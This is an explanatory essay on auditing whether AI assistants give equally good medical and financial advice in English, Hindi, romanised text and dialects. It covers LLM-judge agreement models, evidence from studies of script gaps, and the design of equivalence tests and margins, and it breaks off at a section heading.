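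Statisticians have tried to learn more from agreement by comparing several imperfect graders. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers made mistakes in patients' records without knowing the true answers. Medical researchers use similar methods, called latent class models, to assess tests for infections when they can't observe who is infected. The latent, or hidden, classes are infected and uninfected patients. In an audit, the classes would be good and bad answers, and LLM judges could replace the medical tests.

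A simple case shows how this works. Three judges pass or fail each answer. Assume that they make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate on good and bad answers. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, their agreement rate is:

g₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Two judges who are each 90% accurate agree 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. Three judges form three pairs, which is enough to work backwards from the agreement rates to each judge's accuracy:

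(2a₁ − 1)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1)

If every pair agrees 82% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.64, and the accuracy is either 90% or 10%. Both solutions fit because judges who are wrong 90% of the time agree as often as judges who are right 90% of the time. To settle on 90%, the auditor has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

Fuller models give each judge a separate sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, set out the general formula. If p is the share of good answers, the chance that three judges all pass an answer is:

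p × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

Every other combination of verdicts has a similar expression. A program can estimate each judge's error rates by assuming the majority verdicts are right, then use those rates to update the probability that each answer is good. It repeats both steps, with the updated probabilities in place of the majority verdicts, until the estimates barely change.

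*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) estimated classifiers' accuracy to within a few percent on four datasets by combining agreement between classifiers with logical rules, such as that two labels can't both apply. An auditor could use a similar rule by asking an assistant in Hindi whether a medicine combination is safe and, separately, whether to avoid it. If the assistant answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong.

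### Why independence is hard to justify

Multiplying the judges' sensitivities assumes that, once you know whether an answer is good, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Keddie and colleagues explain that this often fails for medical tests because a severe infection may be easier for every test to detect. Similarly, every LLM judge may catch a claim that ibuprofen is always safe with a blood thinner but miss a subtler mistake about the dose.

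Suppose the three judges all give the same wrong verdict on 10% of answers, perhaps because they learned the same outdated guideline. On the rest, each is independently right 90% of the time. Their true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Their agreement rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.82 = 83.8%, which the formula converts to an estimated accuracy of 91%. The estimate is too high because the shared mistakes raise the agreement rate.

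Shared errors among LLM judges can be at least this serious. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how sentences relate to each other, and estimated how many independent judges they were worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Established ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. However, the reference answers were majority votes of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so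 some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

Better judges don't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the same formula, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was less accurate (91.5%) than that of the original three (93.3%).

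An auditor can use a latent class model that allows for correlated errors, and Keddie and colleagues recommend this even when correlation is uncertain. But the auditor must decide which judges' errors might be related and how, and a wrong choice biases the estimates.

Another design uses only two graders but applies them to two groups. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) explains that this is enough to estimate both graders' sensitivities and specificities and the share of positive cases in each group. In an audit, the groups could be English and Hindi answers. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of tests for a livestock disease, lists what the design assumes. The graders' errors must be independent, and each grader must be equally strict in both groups,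 which the auditor is unsure about. The groups must also have clearly different shares of positive cases, so the method works worst when the assistant's advice is equally good in both languages, which is what the auditor hopes to show.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses only logic and counting, so it doesn't need to assume that experts' errors are independent. If two experts disagree, they can't both be fully correct, but if they agree completely, no combination of scores can be ruled out without further information. The limit on the accuracy gap uses the same kind of reasoning, so it holds however strongly errors in the two languages are related.

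To learn how accurate the matching answers are, the auditor needs experts to mark some of them. When the English and Hindi answers really match and the right answer is the same in both languages, English-speaking experts can mark the English version and their verdict will apply to both. Suppose they mark a random 100 of the 480 matching answers and find 20 wrong. About 384 of the 480 are then right in both languages. Depending on how many of the 20 Hindi answers that disagreed with the English ones are right, the assistant's accuracy in Hindi would be between about 77% and 81%, give or take about 8 points for sampling error. The auditor would not need a Hindi-speaking doctor for this estimate, but someone who reads Hindi would have to confirm that the answers matched.

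## Whether test questions resemble what people type

An audit can use accurate translations and fair graders and still test messages that few users would send. The Devanagari question about ibuprofen and a blood thinner is correctly spelled and names the drug. A woman in Lucknow might instead type "khun patla krne ki dwa leti hu brufen le lu", meaning "I take medicine to thin the blood, should I take Brufen?" Her message is in Roman letters, leaves out some vowels and all punctuation, and uses a brand name. An assistant that answers the Devanagari question well may not answer hers well.

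*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) draws on 781 questions that users of an Indian pregnancy service sent in English, Hindi and Assamese. Many users had trouble finding and understanding health information, or found it hard to reach a clinic. Their questions were often short, left out important details and mixed languages. People who write like this may also be the ones who most need good advice.

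### Messages from mothers in India

The most direct evidence comes from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which sampled 3,153 WhatsApp messages that an Indian maternal-health charity had provided from pregnant women, mothers and other caregivers. Of these, 321 were in English and the rest in Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi or Nepali. By the paper's count, 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanised, but only about 39% of the Marathi ones.

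Annotators labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell ("insufficient information"). When they labelled 200 messages twice, independently, the labels matched 87.5% of the time. Eight models then labelled the same messages. Khullar and colleagues scored the models with weighted F1, which averages the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each label, giving more weight to the more common ones.

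The five strongest models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 1 to 8 points lower on average on romanised messages than on messages in native script. The gaps varied by language and reached 24 points in Nepali. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 81.8 on Kannada in native script and 59.5 on romanised Kannada.

For most models, scores in native script were about as high as in English or slightly higher. An auditor who compared English with Devanagari Hindi could therefore find no gap at all, even though most Hindi speakers were getting worse results. Suppose an assistant is right on 85% of Devanagari messages and 75% of romanised ones. If 83% of messages are romanised, its accuracy for Hindi users is:

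0.17 × 85% + 0.83 × 75% = 76.7%

A test in Devanagari alone would overstate this by about 8 points.

### Is it the script or the question?

People who type in Latin letters may also ask different, and possibly harder, questions. To check, Khullar and colleagues took 453 emergency prompts from HealthBench and had GPT-4o translate each into all six languages, in both native script and Latin letters, so the medical content was meant to be identical. Across five models, scores averaged 5.4 points lower in Latin letters than in native script.

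This is good evidence that different questions don't explain the whole gap. But GPT-4o made both versions, so any mistakes specific to its romanised text would add to the measured drop. On the other hand, a model's romanised Hindi is probably more regular than what people type in a hurry, which would make the measured drop too small.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, having GPT-4o convert the real romanised messages into native script or English. These were the weighted F1 scores:

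| Messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Native script, as typed | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanised, as typed | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanised, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanised, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Converting the romanised messages to native script removed nearly all of Qwen's gap and reversed GPT-4o's. If the romanised messages had been medically harder, they should have stayed harder after conversion. However, conversion can also correct spelling and expand abbreviations, so the gain may not come from the change of script alone.

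Some models also seem to read romanised text correctly and then make the wrong decision. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5.1 check the reasoning that another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote before labelling each message. Among the messages Qwen3-32B labelled wrongly, its reasoning captured the message's meaning in 73% of cases for romanised Hindi, but only 26% for romanised Telugu. An auditor who tested an assistant by asking it to paraphrase romanised Hindi messages could therefore miss most of its mistakes.

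Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the charity. They multiplied the number of people its programmes have reached (41 million) by the share of sampled messages that were romanised (56%) and the average performance loss (8.6%). The estimate assumes that everyone the charity has reached sends a message to an AI system, so it is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

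### The errors change in kind

The average scores also hide which mistakes the models made. This table shows the results for four of the strongest models, averaged:

| Correct label | Model's label | English | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
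| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models identified almost the same share of emergencies in both scripts. But when they missed one, they more often labelled it a non-emergency in native script and too vague in romanised text.

If 1,000 people wrote in each script and 100 of each group had an emergency, then at these rates the models would wrongly treat about 21 emergencies as non-urgent in native script and 15 in romanised text. They would label another 12 emergencies as too vague in native script and another 19 in romanised text. Among the 900 people in each group without an emergency, they would mislabel about 149 in native script and 293 in romanised text.

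Weighted F1 is higher for native script because the models make far fewer errors there in total, but a doctor might care more about the six extra emergencies that the models dismissed. The harm from a "too vague" label depends on what the assistant does next. If it immediately asks whether the woman is bleeding, she may lose only a minute. If it sends a general reply and stops, she may not get help.

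One of the messages GPT-4o labelled as too vague was "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", which asks what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. It correctly labelled a similar question in Marathi script as a non-emergency. Needless follow-up questions are a minor failure for one user, but they could make an assistant tiresome for people who already find it hard to explain themselves.

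Raising the average score can make dangerous errors more common. Khullar and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to convert every message into clean native script and reason step by step before choosing a label. On romanised messages, its weighted F1 rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%, a drop that an audit of weighted F1 alone would miss. Using the prompt only for messages that GPT-4o had initially called too vague raised weighted F1 to 82.5 and the share of emergencies caught to 69.3%.

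### Plainer questions, thinner answers

People also differ in how much medical vocabulary they use. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, tested whether this affects the answers they get. They started with 60 low-risk medical questions and wrote versions that varied in language (English or Chinese), register (formal or colloquial) and signs of health literacy (high or low). They also varied how the question opened and whether the user cited an authority or acknowledged that the model wasn't a doctor:

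60 questions × 2 languages × 2 registers × 2 literacy levels × 3 openings × 3 framings = 4,320 prompts

A prompt with high-literacy wording uses the term "the 9-valent human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine", while one with low-literacy wording uses "the 9-type HPV shot". Five models answered every prompt: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B.

The models almost never refused or buried their answers in disclaimers, and two medically trained annotators found no factual errors in the 230 answers they checked. The answers differed in what they left out. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, rated how much useful substance each answer had lost, such as a threshold, a timeline or a next step, on a scale from 1 (fully informative) to 5 (no medical substance).

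Xu and colleagues summarise the differences with a Differential Treatment Index, which subtracts one average rating from another. To isolate literacy, they keep the language and register fixed:

literacy index = rating (English, formal, low literacy) − rating (English, formal, high literacy)

To isolate language, they keep the other two features fixed:

language index = rating (Chinese, formal, high literacy) − rating (English, formal, high literacy)

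A third version compares colloquial, low-literacy Chinese prompts with formal, high-literacy English ones. A positive number means the first group of prompts got thinner answers.

The literacy index was positive for all five models, ranging from 0.08 to 0.15. The language index was negative for four of them, ranging from -0.34 to -0.08, which means their Chinese answers were more informative than their English ones. Llama's language index was +0.11, so its English answers were more informative.

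Literacy had a consistent but small effect, averaging 0.117 points across all the prompts. This is equivalent to about one answer in nine becoming a full point worse. Citing an authority in an English prompt made answers less substantial by almost the same amount, 0.116 points.

Some of the literacy effect may also come from the rewriting. The high-literacy versions of one question ask how the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, is scored. A low-literacy Chinese version doesn't name the GAD-7 and asks only how people can tell whether they are always worried, what such a self-check covers and how it is scored. A model might reasonably describe a different questionnaire, and it would lose marks against a checklist written for the GAD-7. People who don't know the name of a test do ask questions like this, but the two versions no longer ask for exactly the same thing.

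The judge's ratings of lost substance matched human ratings exactly on 81.7% of the 230 answers and were never more than one point away. Weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more, was 0.79. Agreement was lower, at 72.8%, on whether the answer gave clear next steps. Xu and colleagues found no sign that the judge favoured GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as the judge. These figures can't rule out that the judge was slightly more lenient in Chinese, which would make the language index negative even if the answers were equally good. The literacy index is less exposed to this problem because it compares English answers with each other.

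Xu and colleagues then gave the models 300 real posts, half from Reddit and half from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. They ranked the ten combinations of model and language by how much substance the answers lost, and this ranking correlated at 0.71 with the ranking from the written prompts. The correlation suggests that *MIRA* can help a company choose between models. It doesn't show that real users with low health literacy get less substantive answers, because the researchers didn't compare users by literacy.

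### Patients' own words

Longer stories can cause problems too. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, took 1,000 cases from American medical exams and had a model retell each one in the voice of a clinician, of a patient worried about money and work, and of a patient who spoke in terms of family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% accuracy on the clinical versions, 54.6% on the money-and-work versions and 53.1% on the family-and-metaphor versions.

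In one case, the clinical version stated that the patient had no hallucinations, while the patient's version read, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the patient's version, most of the models switched their diagnosis to a form of dementia known for causing hallucinations, apparently treating the figure of speech as a symptom.

These models were small, and all the cases were in English. The patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and usually added medical details. Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences and found that they explained little of the gap, but they don't claim that the voice alone caused it. The retellings averaged 261 and 301 words, much longer than the WhatsApp messages in *Script Gap*, so an assistant could handle one kind well and fail on the other.

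### Dialects and mixed languages

Arabic shows why a single score per language isn't enough. Formal writing uses Modern Standard Arabic, but people speak dialects that have no standard spelling. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) translated the same questions, covering 32 subjects, into several dialects. Average accuracy was lower in every dialect than in Modern Standard Arabic or English.

Models can also perform differently across dialects of the same language. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compared two Arabic dialects and found that almost every model scored higher in the more prestigious one. The margin was often small, but the best accuracy was only about 66%, which could hide part of the effect, because a question that a model can't answer in either dialect can't show a difference between them. It is more revealing to take the questions a model gets right in one dialect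 and count how many it gets wrong in the other.

Most of this evidence comes from exam-style questions, which are a poor guide to how an assistant handles a conversation with a patient. Auditors who want to test such conversations in Arabic can start with the set in *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which clinicians wrote in Modern Standard Arabic and which includes checked versions in four dialects.

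*Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested open models on code-switching, using romanised instructions that mixed Indian languages with English. Performance fell steadily as the mixing increased. These were general instructions rather than health questions, and the leading assistants may cope better, but the result suggests that an auditor should record how heavily each message is mixed. A test in which every message contains one English word could miss failures on messages that switch back and forth. A single word can also cause an error, as when a model in the Indian hospital's chatbot, mentioned earlier, misread an English question because of one Hindi word.

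### What is known about money

Evidence about financial advice is much weaker. *Multilingual Conversational AI for Financial Assistance* (Hazarika, Rajpoot and colleagues, 2025) describes an Indian company's investment assistant. The English version completed 20% to 45% fewer tasks when given questions in Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati and mixed languages than when given questions in English. One user question was "mera equity exposure kitna hai?", or "how much is my equity exposure?" An early redesign identified this as Hinglish, the everyday mix of Hindi and English, but couldn't reliably match it to the right tool.

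Financial vocabulary seemed to make the mixing harder to handle. A small language-detection model the company tried was right on 85.4% of general Hinglish messages but only 63.7% of financial ones. The company says it eventually matched its English success rate by rewriting each question in standard English before processing it. The company is reporting on its own product, however, and completing a task, such as looking up a balance, is different from giving good advice.

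Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, ran a much larger test, with 39,150 prompts in English and Hinglish. They asked nine models what salary, pay rise or freelance fee an Indian technology worker should expect or ask for. They changed one detail about the person at a time, such as caste, religion or whether they came from a city or a village, and measured the difference between two answers a and b as:

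gap = |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2) × 100

If a model suggests 900,000 rupees to one person and 1,100,000 to another with the same qualifications, the gap is 20%. The gap averaged 20.2% across all the models. For DeepSeek V3.2, the average rose from 26.7% in English to 38.7% in Hinglish, while for Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. An auditor who tested only in English would underestimate DeepSeek's bias in Hinglish and overestimate Haiku's.

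The study compares groups of people within each language. It doesn't measure whether the amounts were accurate or whether Hinglish speakers were told to ask for less than English speakers. There seems to be no published test of whether advice about savings, debt or tax is less accurate in dialect, romanised text or mixed language, so an auditor would have to collect that evidence.

### Real messages or rewritten ones

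Real messages contain users' own spellings, omissions and mixing of languages. But different people write about different problems, so a difference in scores between languages may come from the content of the messages. Real messages are also private, and they come only from people who already use the service, so later samples will miss anyone who gave up after two useless replies.

Rewriting a message lets researchers change one feature and keep the rest, but the result can be artificial. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) notes that most tests of African American English start with standard English and convert it by rule or with a model, which underestimates the effect of real dialect. The paper started from real African American English and found that all six models tested preferred to continue it in standard English.

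Rewriting can also change the medical content by accident. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included a check for this. GPT-4o rewrote English descriptions of patients to sound more emotional or more uncertain, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Physicians then judged, for both the original and rewritten cases, whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

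The researchers then kept only the cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. On these, the physicians' average accuracy changed by less than a point, but GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. An earlier study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), also found that changes in style affected models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation doesn't prove that two descriptions are medically identical. But it is a much better check than asking a model whether it has preserved the meaning.

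### Using both

An auditor can get most of the benefits of both methods by starting with real messages and tidying them, instead of starting with tidy questions and adding mistakes. The messy version is then authentic, and the tidied version only has to be clear. Bilingual speakers should do the tidying, because a model may silently guess what an unclear word means. They should correct the spelling and script but not add facts that the user left out.

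Suppose an auditor does this with messages from English and Hindi users, then translates the tidied Hindi messages into English. The shares of good answers might be:

| Who wrote the message | As typed | Tidied, same language | Tidied, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English users | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Hindi users | 78% | 84% | 87% |

The gap that users experience is 12 points. Four points remain when both sets of messages are in tidy English (91 − 87), so they come from what the two groups ask. Another three come from the language (87 − 84). Untidy typing costs English users one point and Hindi users six, which accounts for the other five:

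12 = 4 (content) + 3 (language) + 5 (typing)

This separates how people type from what they ask, extending the earlier split between user and model effects. The company could reduce the effect of typing by converting romanised text, provided it checked that the assistant didn't start missing emergencies. The estimate of the language effect is only as reliable as the translation.

Doctors should judge the original and tidied versions separately, as in *Sense and Sensitivity*. If the doctors would give different advice for the two versions, the pair can't be used to measure how much typing matters. The auditor should still keep the original, because messages that even doctors find unclear may be the ones most likely to lead to harm. A good answer to these messages might be to ask for more information. If someone writes only that they are a "BP patient", the assistant should ask about symptoms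 and readings, and the rubric should give it credit for doing so in every language.

The sample should also match how people write. An auditor can collect extra messages in rare dialects so that each dialect gets a usable score, then weight the scores by how common each dialect is in real messages. Data that links people's writing to their background can help show whom a low score affects. In *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP*, Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi (2025) collected 2,170 health-related responses from Kenyans, along with the writers' income, education, gender and tribe. The responses include dialect, English mixed with Swahili, and Sheng, an urban slang. They aren't questions to an assistant, but a local clinician could use them to write realistic ones.

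Written prompts are still necessary for dangerous situations that rarely appear in a sample. A few thousand real messages might include nobody who took ibuprofen with a blood thinner and then noticed black stools. Jha and colleagues used synthetic questions to test parts of their chatbot, such as how well it found the right medical guidance, but considered them unsuitable for judging the whole system, so they used the 781 real questions for that. An auditor could similarly have local clinicians write prompts about rare emergencies in the style of real messages, and report those results separately from the score for everyday use.

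## How to show that a remaining gap is small enough

Suppose the auditor has repaired the translations and checked the graders, then asks the assistant 200 parallel questions. The assistant answers 180 correctly in English and 174 in Hindi, a gap of 3 percentage points. It gets 13 questions right only in English and 7 only in Hindi. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, gives a p-value of 0.26, which means that an assistant equally good in both languages would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The company reports "no significant difference" and concludes that Hindi speakers get equally good advice.

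A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the gap is small. The 90% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −0.7 to 6.7 points, so the assistant could be slightly better in Hindi or nearly 7 points worse. If it were 4 points worse, a test of this size would find no significant difference more than half the time. A company that wanted this result could make it more likely by asking fewer questions.

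Medical researchers often mistakenly claim equivalence because a test failed to find a difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. Researchers made this mistake in 67% of the reports. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit, fixed beforehand, on how large a difference would still count as equal. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims by AI companies and researchers that a compressed model, which is cheaper to run, was as good as the original. None of the claims included a limit set in advance.

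### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, the auditor starts by assuming that the languages differ by at least the equivalence margin, not that they are equal, and drops that assumption only if the data rule it out. The margin can't be zero because, as *Through the looking glass* explains, only an infinite sample could show exact equality.

With a margin of 3 points, the assistant passes if the whole 90% interval lies between −3 and +3. This is the same as passing two one-sided tests, one ruling out that Hindi is worse by 3 points or more and the other ruling out that it is better by 3 points or more. If d is the observed gap, m the margin and SE the standard error (a measure of how much the gap would vary between samples of questions), both of these must be true:

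(m − d) / SE > 1.645

(m + d) / SE > 1.645

Suppose 1,200 parallel questions give a gap of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.91. The two test statistics are 2.7 and 3.8, so the assistant passes.

The table shows four possible audits. In the first three, 10% of the questions have discordant results, meaning the assistant was right in only one language. The last is the 1,000-question example from earlier, where 13% were discordant.

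| Parallel questions | Observed gap | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 | −0.7 to 6.7 | Neither a difference nor equality shown |
| 1,200 | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 | Equal within the margin |
| 5,000 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Hindi is worse, but within the margin |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 6.9 | The gap is larger than the margin |

The third result happens in practice, though it may look contradictory. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of English and Korean puzzles, used a margin of 10 points, and 12 models passed. Four of them also had detectable gaps between the languages, of up to 4.8 points. Whether gaps of that size count as equal performance depends entirely on the margin, and 10 points would be hard to defend for advice about medicines.

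Drug regulators use equivalence tests too, but they often use a one-sided version called a non-inferiority test, in which researchers need to show only that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than the margin. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains that researchers compare the two drugs because giving patients a placebo can be unethical when an effective treatment already exists for a serious illness.

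An auditor who only wants to know whether Hindi speakers are worse served can use the same method, with English in place of the existing drug. Hindi passes if the upper end of the interval is below 3 points. But if the company claims that its advice is equal, the auditor should use the two-sided test, because the claim would also be false if the assistant served English speakers much worse.

Regulators also accept a smaller chance of error. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a 95% interval, which gives a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a drug that is exactly at the limit, compared with 5% for a 90% interval.

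### How many questions the auditor needs

If there is really no gap, the number of questions needed for a 90% chance of passing is:

n = ((1.645 + 1.645) × s / m)²

The first 1.645 sets the 5% error rate. The second sets the chance of passing at 90%, leaving a 5% chance of failing on each side. For parallel questions, s² is the share of questions answered correctly in only one language. For separate sets of questions, it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy in each language.

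With 10% discordant results, the auditor needs about 1,200 parallel questions:

(3.29 × √0.10 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,200

With separate sets and 90% accuracy, s² is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the auditor needs about 2,165 questions in each language:

(3.29 × √0.18 / 0.03)² ≈ 2,165

Other claims need different numbers, rounded here to the nearest 5:

| Claim | Parallel questions | Separate questions, per language |
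|---|---|---|
| Gap under 3 points either way | 1,200 | 2,165 |
| Hindi worse by less than 3 points | 950 | 1,715 |
| Gap under 3 points either way, when Hindi is really 1 point worse | 2,140 | 4,025 |
| Gap under 1 point either way | 10,820 | 19,480 |

Singh publishes similar figures for compressed models, but they don't suit a two-sided claim, which requires passing two one-sided tests. Singh's formula uses 0.84 in place of the second 1.645, which gives an 80% chance of passing a single test but only about a 60% chance of passing both.

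The 10% figure is a guess that the auditor should check with a small pilot. If 20% of results were discordant, the auditor would need twice as many parallel questions, or 2,400.

Under these assumptions, an assistant can't pass a test with 200 parallel questions. Even if it got the same score in both languages, the interval would run from −3.7 to 3.7 points. The auditor would have to set a margin of about 7.4 points to give the assistant a 90% chance of passing.

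The interval accounts only for chance in which questions the auditor chose. If the grader is stricter in Hindi, asking more questions won't remove that bias. If the auditor has corrected for strictness but the correction could still be off by a point either way, the interval has to fit within 2 points instead of 3, which takes about 2,700 parallel questions.

### A careless test finds equality

Careless work can make it easier for an equivalence trial to succeed, even though it makes it harder for an ordinary trial to show that a drug is better. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial unable to detect differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. In an audit, very easy questions or an LLM judge that passes nearly everything would have the same effect.

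Drug researchers can include a placebo group to check that a trial is able to detect a difference between a new drug and an existing one. If the existing drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial couldn't have detected that difference. An auditor could similarly include an older model that is known to be much worse in Hindi. If the audit finds no gap for that model, it provides little evidence that the new model's advice is equally good in Hindi.

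Missing answers can also hide a gap. If the assistant fails to reply to 5% of Hindi questions and the auditor drops those questions, the score doesn't reflect the failures. The auditor should decide beforehand to count missing answers as wrong.

### Twenty languages and their dialects

Suppose the company claims that its advice in each of twenty languages is as good as in English. The auditor can test each language at the usual 5% error rate, because one failure is enough to reject the claim. But even a true claim could easily fail by chance. If each language has a 90% chance of passing, and the results are independent, all twenty would pass only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Raising that chance to 90% takes about 2,200 parallel questions per language.

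If the company instead wants to certify each passing language separately, it has to guard against false passes. If all twenty languages were exactly at the 3-point limit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by twenty, which also raises the number of questions needed to about 2,200. Holm's method, which *NOLLI* used for its 12 models, gives the same protection and is slightly less demanding.

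These calculations treat each language's result as independent, but every language uses the same questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, acknowledges a similar problem in its pooled results. Asking 1,200 questions in twenty languages gives 24,000 comparisons with English but covers only 1,200 questions. If an important topic is missing from those questions, it goes untested in every language.

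Averaging the gaps across languages would take less work, but it could hide a large gap in one language. If 19 languages had no gap and one had a gap of 40 points, the average would be 2 points.

A claim about languages the auditor didn't test is weaker still. Suppose the assistant supports 100 languages, the auditor picks 20 at random, and all 20 truly meet the margin. As many as 12 of the other 80 could plausibly still fail. If the auditor picked the 20 most widely used languages, the result would provide almost no evidence about the other 80.

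Dialects raise the same difficulty within a language. Suppose 5% of Hindi speakers write in a dialect in which the assistant scores 30 points lower. That adds only 1.5 points to the overall gap, so Hindi could still pass. A sample of 1,200 questions would include about 60 in the dialect, enough to notice a 30-point drop but far too few to show that a gap is under 3 points. The auditor would need another 1,200 questions for that dialect, and as many for every other dialect or script the claim covers.

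Auditors who can't run a large enough test should publish the interval and say that equality has not been shown. They should not set a looser margin, such as 10 points for dialects, just because their test can meet it. The European Medicines Agency says it is not good practice to define "an arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size can't meet the proper standard.

### Who sets the margin

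The company being audited would benefit from a wide margin, and so would an auditor on a fixed budget, because testing against a wide margin takes fewer questions. The users who get the extra wrong answers have the most to lose. A regulator or other independent body should therefore set the margin, with advice from clinicians or financial advisers and from people who speak the languages. For drug trials, the European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts in the field or patient representatives.

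The auditor should publish the margin before anyone sees the results, because a small change in the margin can change the conclusion. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether compressed models were non-inferior on 542 programming tasks, with a 3-point margin. Two comparisons had adjusted p-values of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a slightly wider margin could have made both pass.

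Some researchers base the margin on how much people disagree. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points out of 100, partly because this was less than the typical disagreement between the people scoring the translations. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) calculates its margin from the variation between human annotators. This approach makes sense for deciding whether a model can replace an annotator, but it is a poor basis for an audit of advice, because careless graders disagree more and would widen the margin.

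A better basis is harm:

margin = acceptable extra harm per question / chance that a wrong answer causes harm

Suppose the people setting the margin will accept at most one extra serious injury per 10,000 questions, and one wrong answer in 200 leads to a serious injury. The margin is then 0.0001 / 0.005, or 2 percentage points. It might be wider for general questions about budgeting. Both inputs are hard to estimate, but people can argue about them openly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which uses a 2-point margin for comparing automated decision methods, similarly advises a smaller one when wrong actions have very serious consequences.

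Drug regulators also start from the existing drug's benefit over a placebo. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* says that a new drug typically has to preserve at least half of that benefit. If English advice raised the share of people who made a safe choice from 70% to 80%, keeping half of the benefit would allow a margin of 5 points. An auditor will rarely know how much the advice helps, though. The European Medicines Agency also warns that keeping a given share of the benefit doesn't by itself make the loss acceptable. Losing half the benefit of a very effective treatment could do a lot of harm.

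### Dangerous errors and a minimum standard

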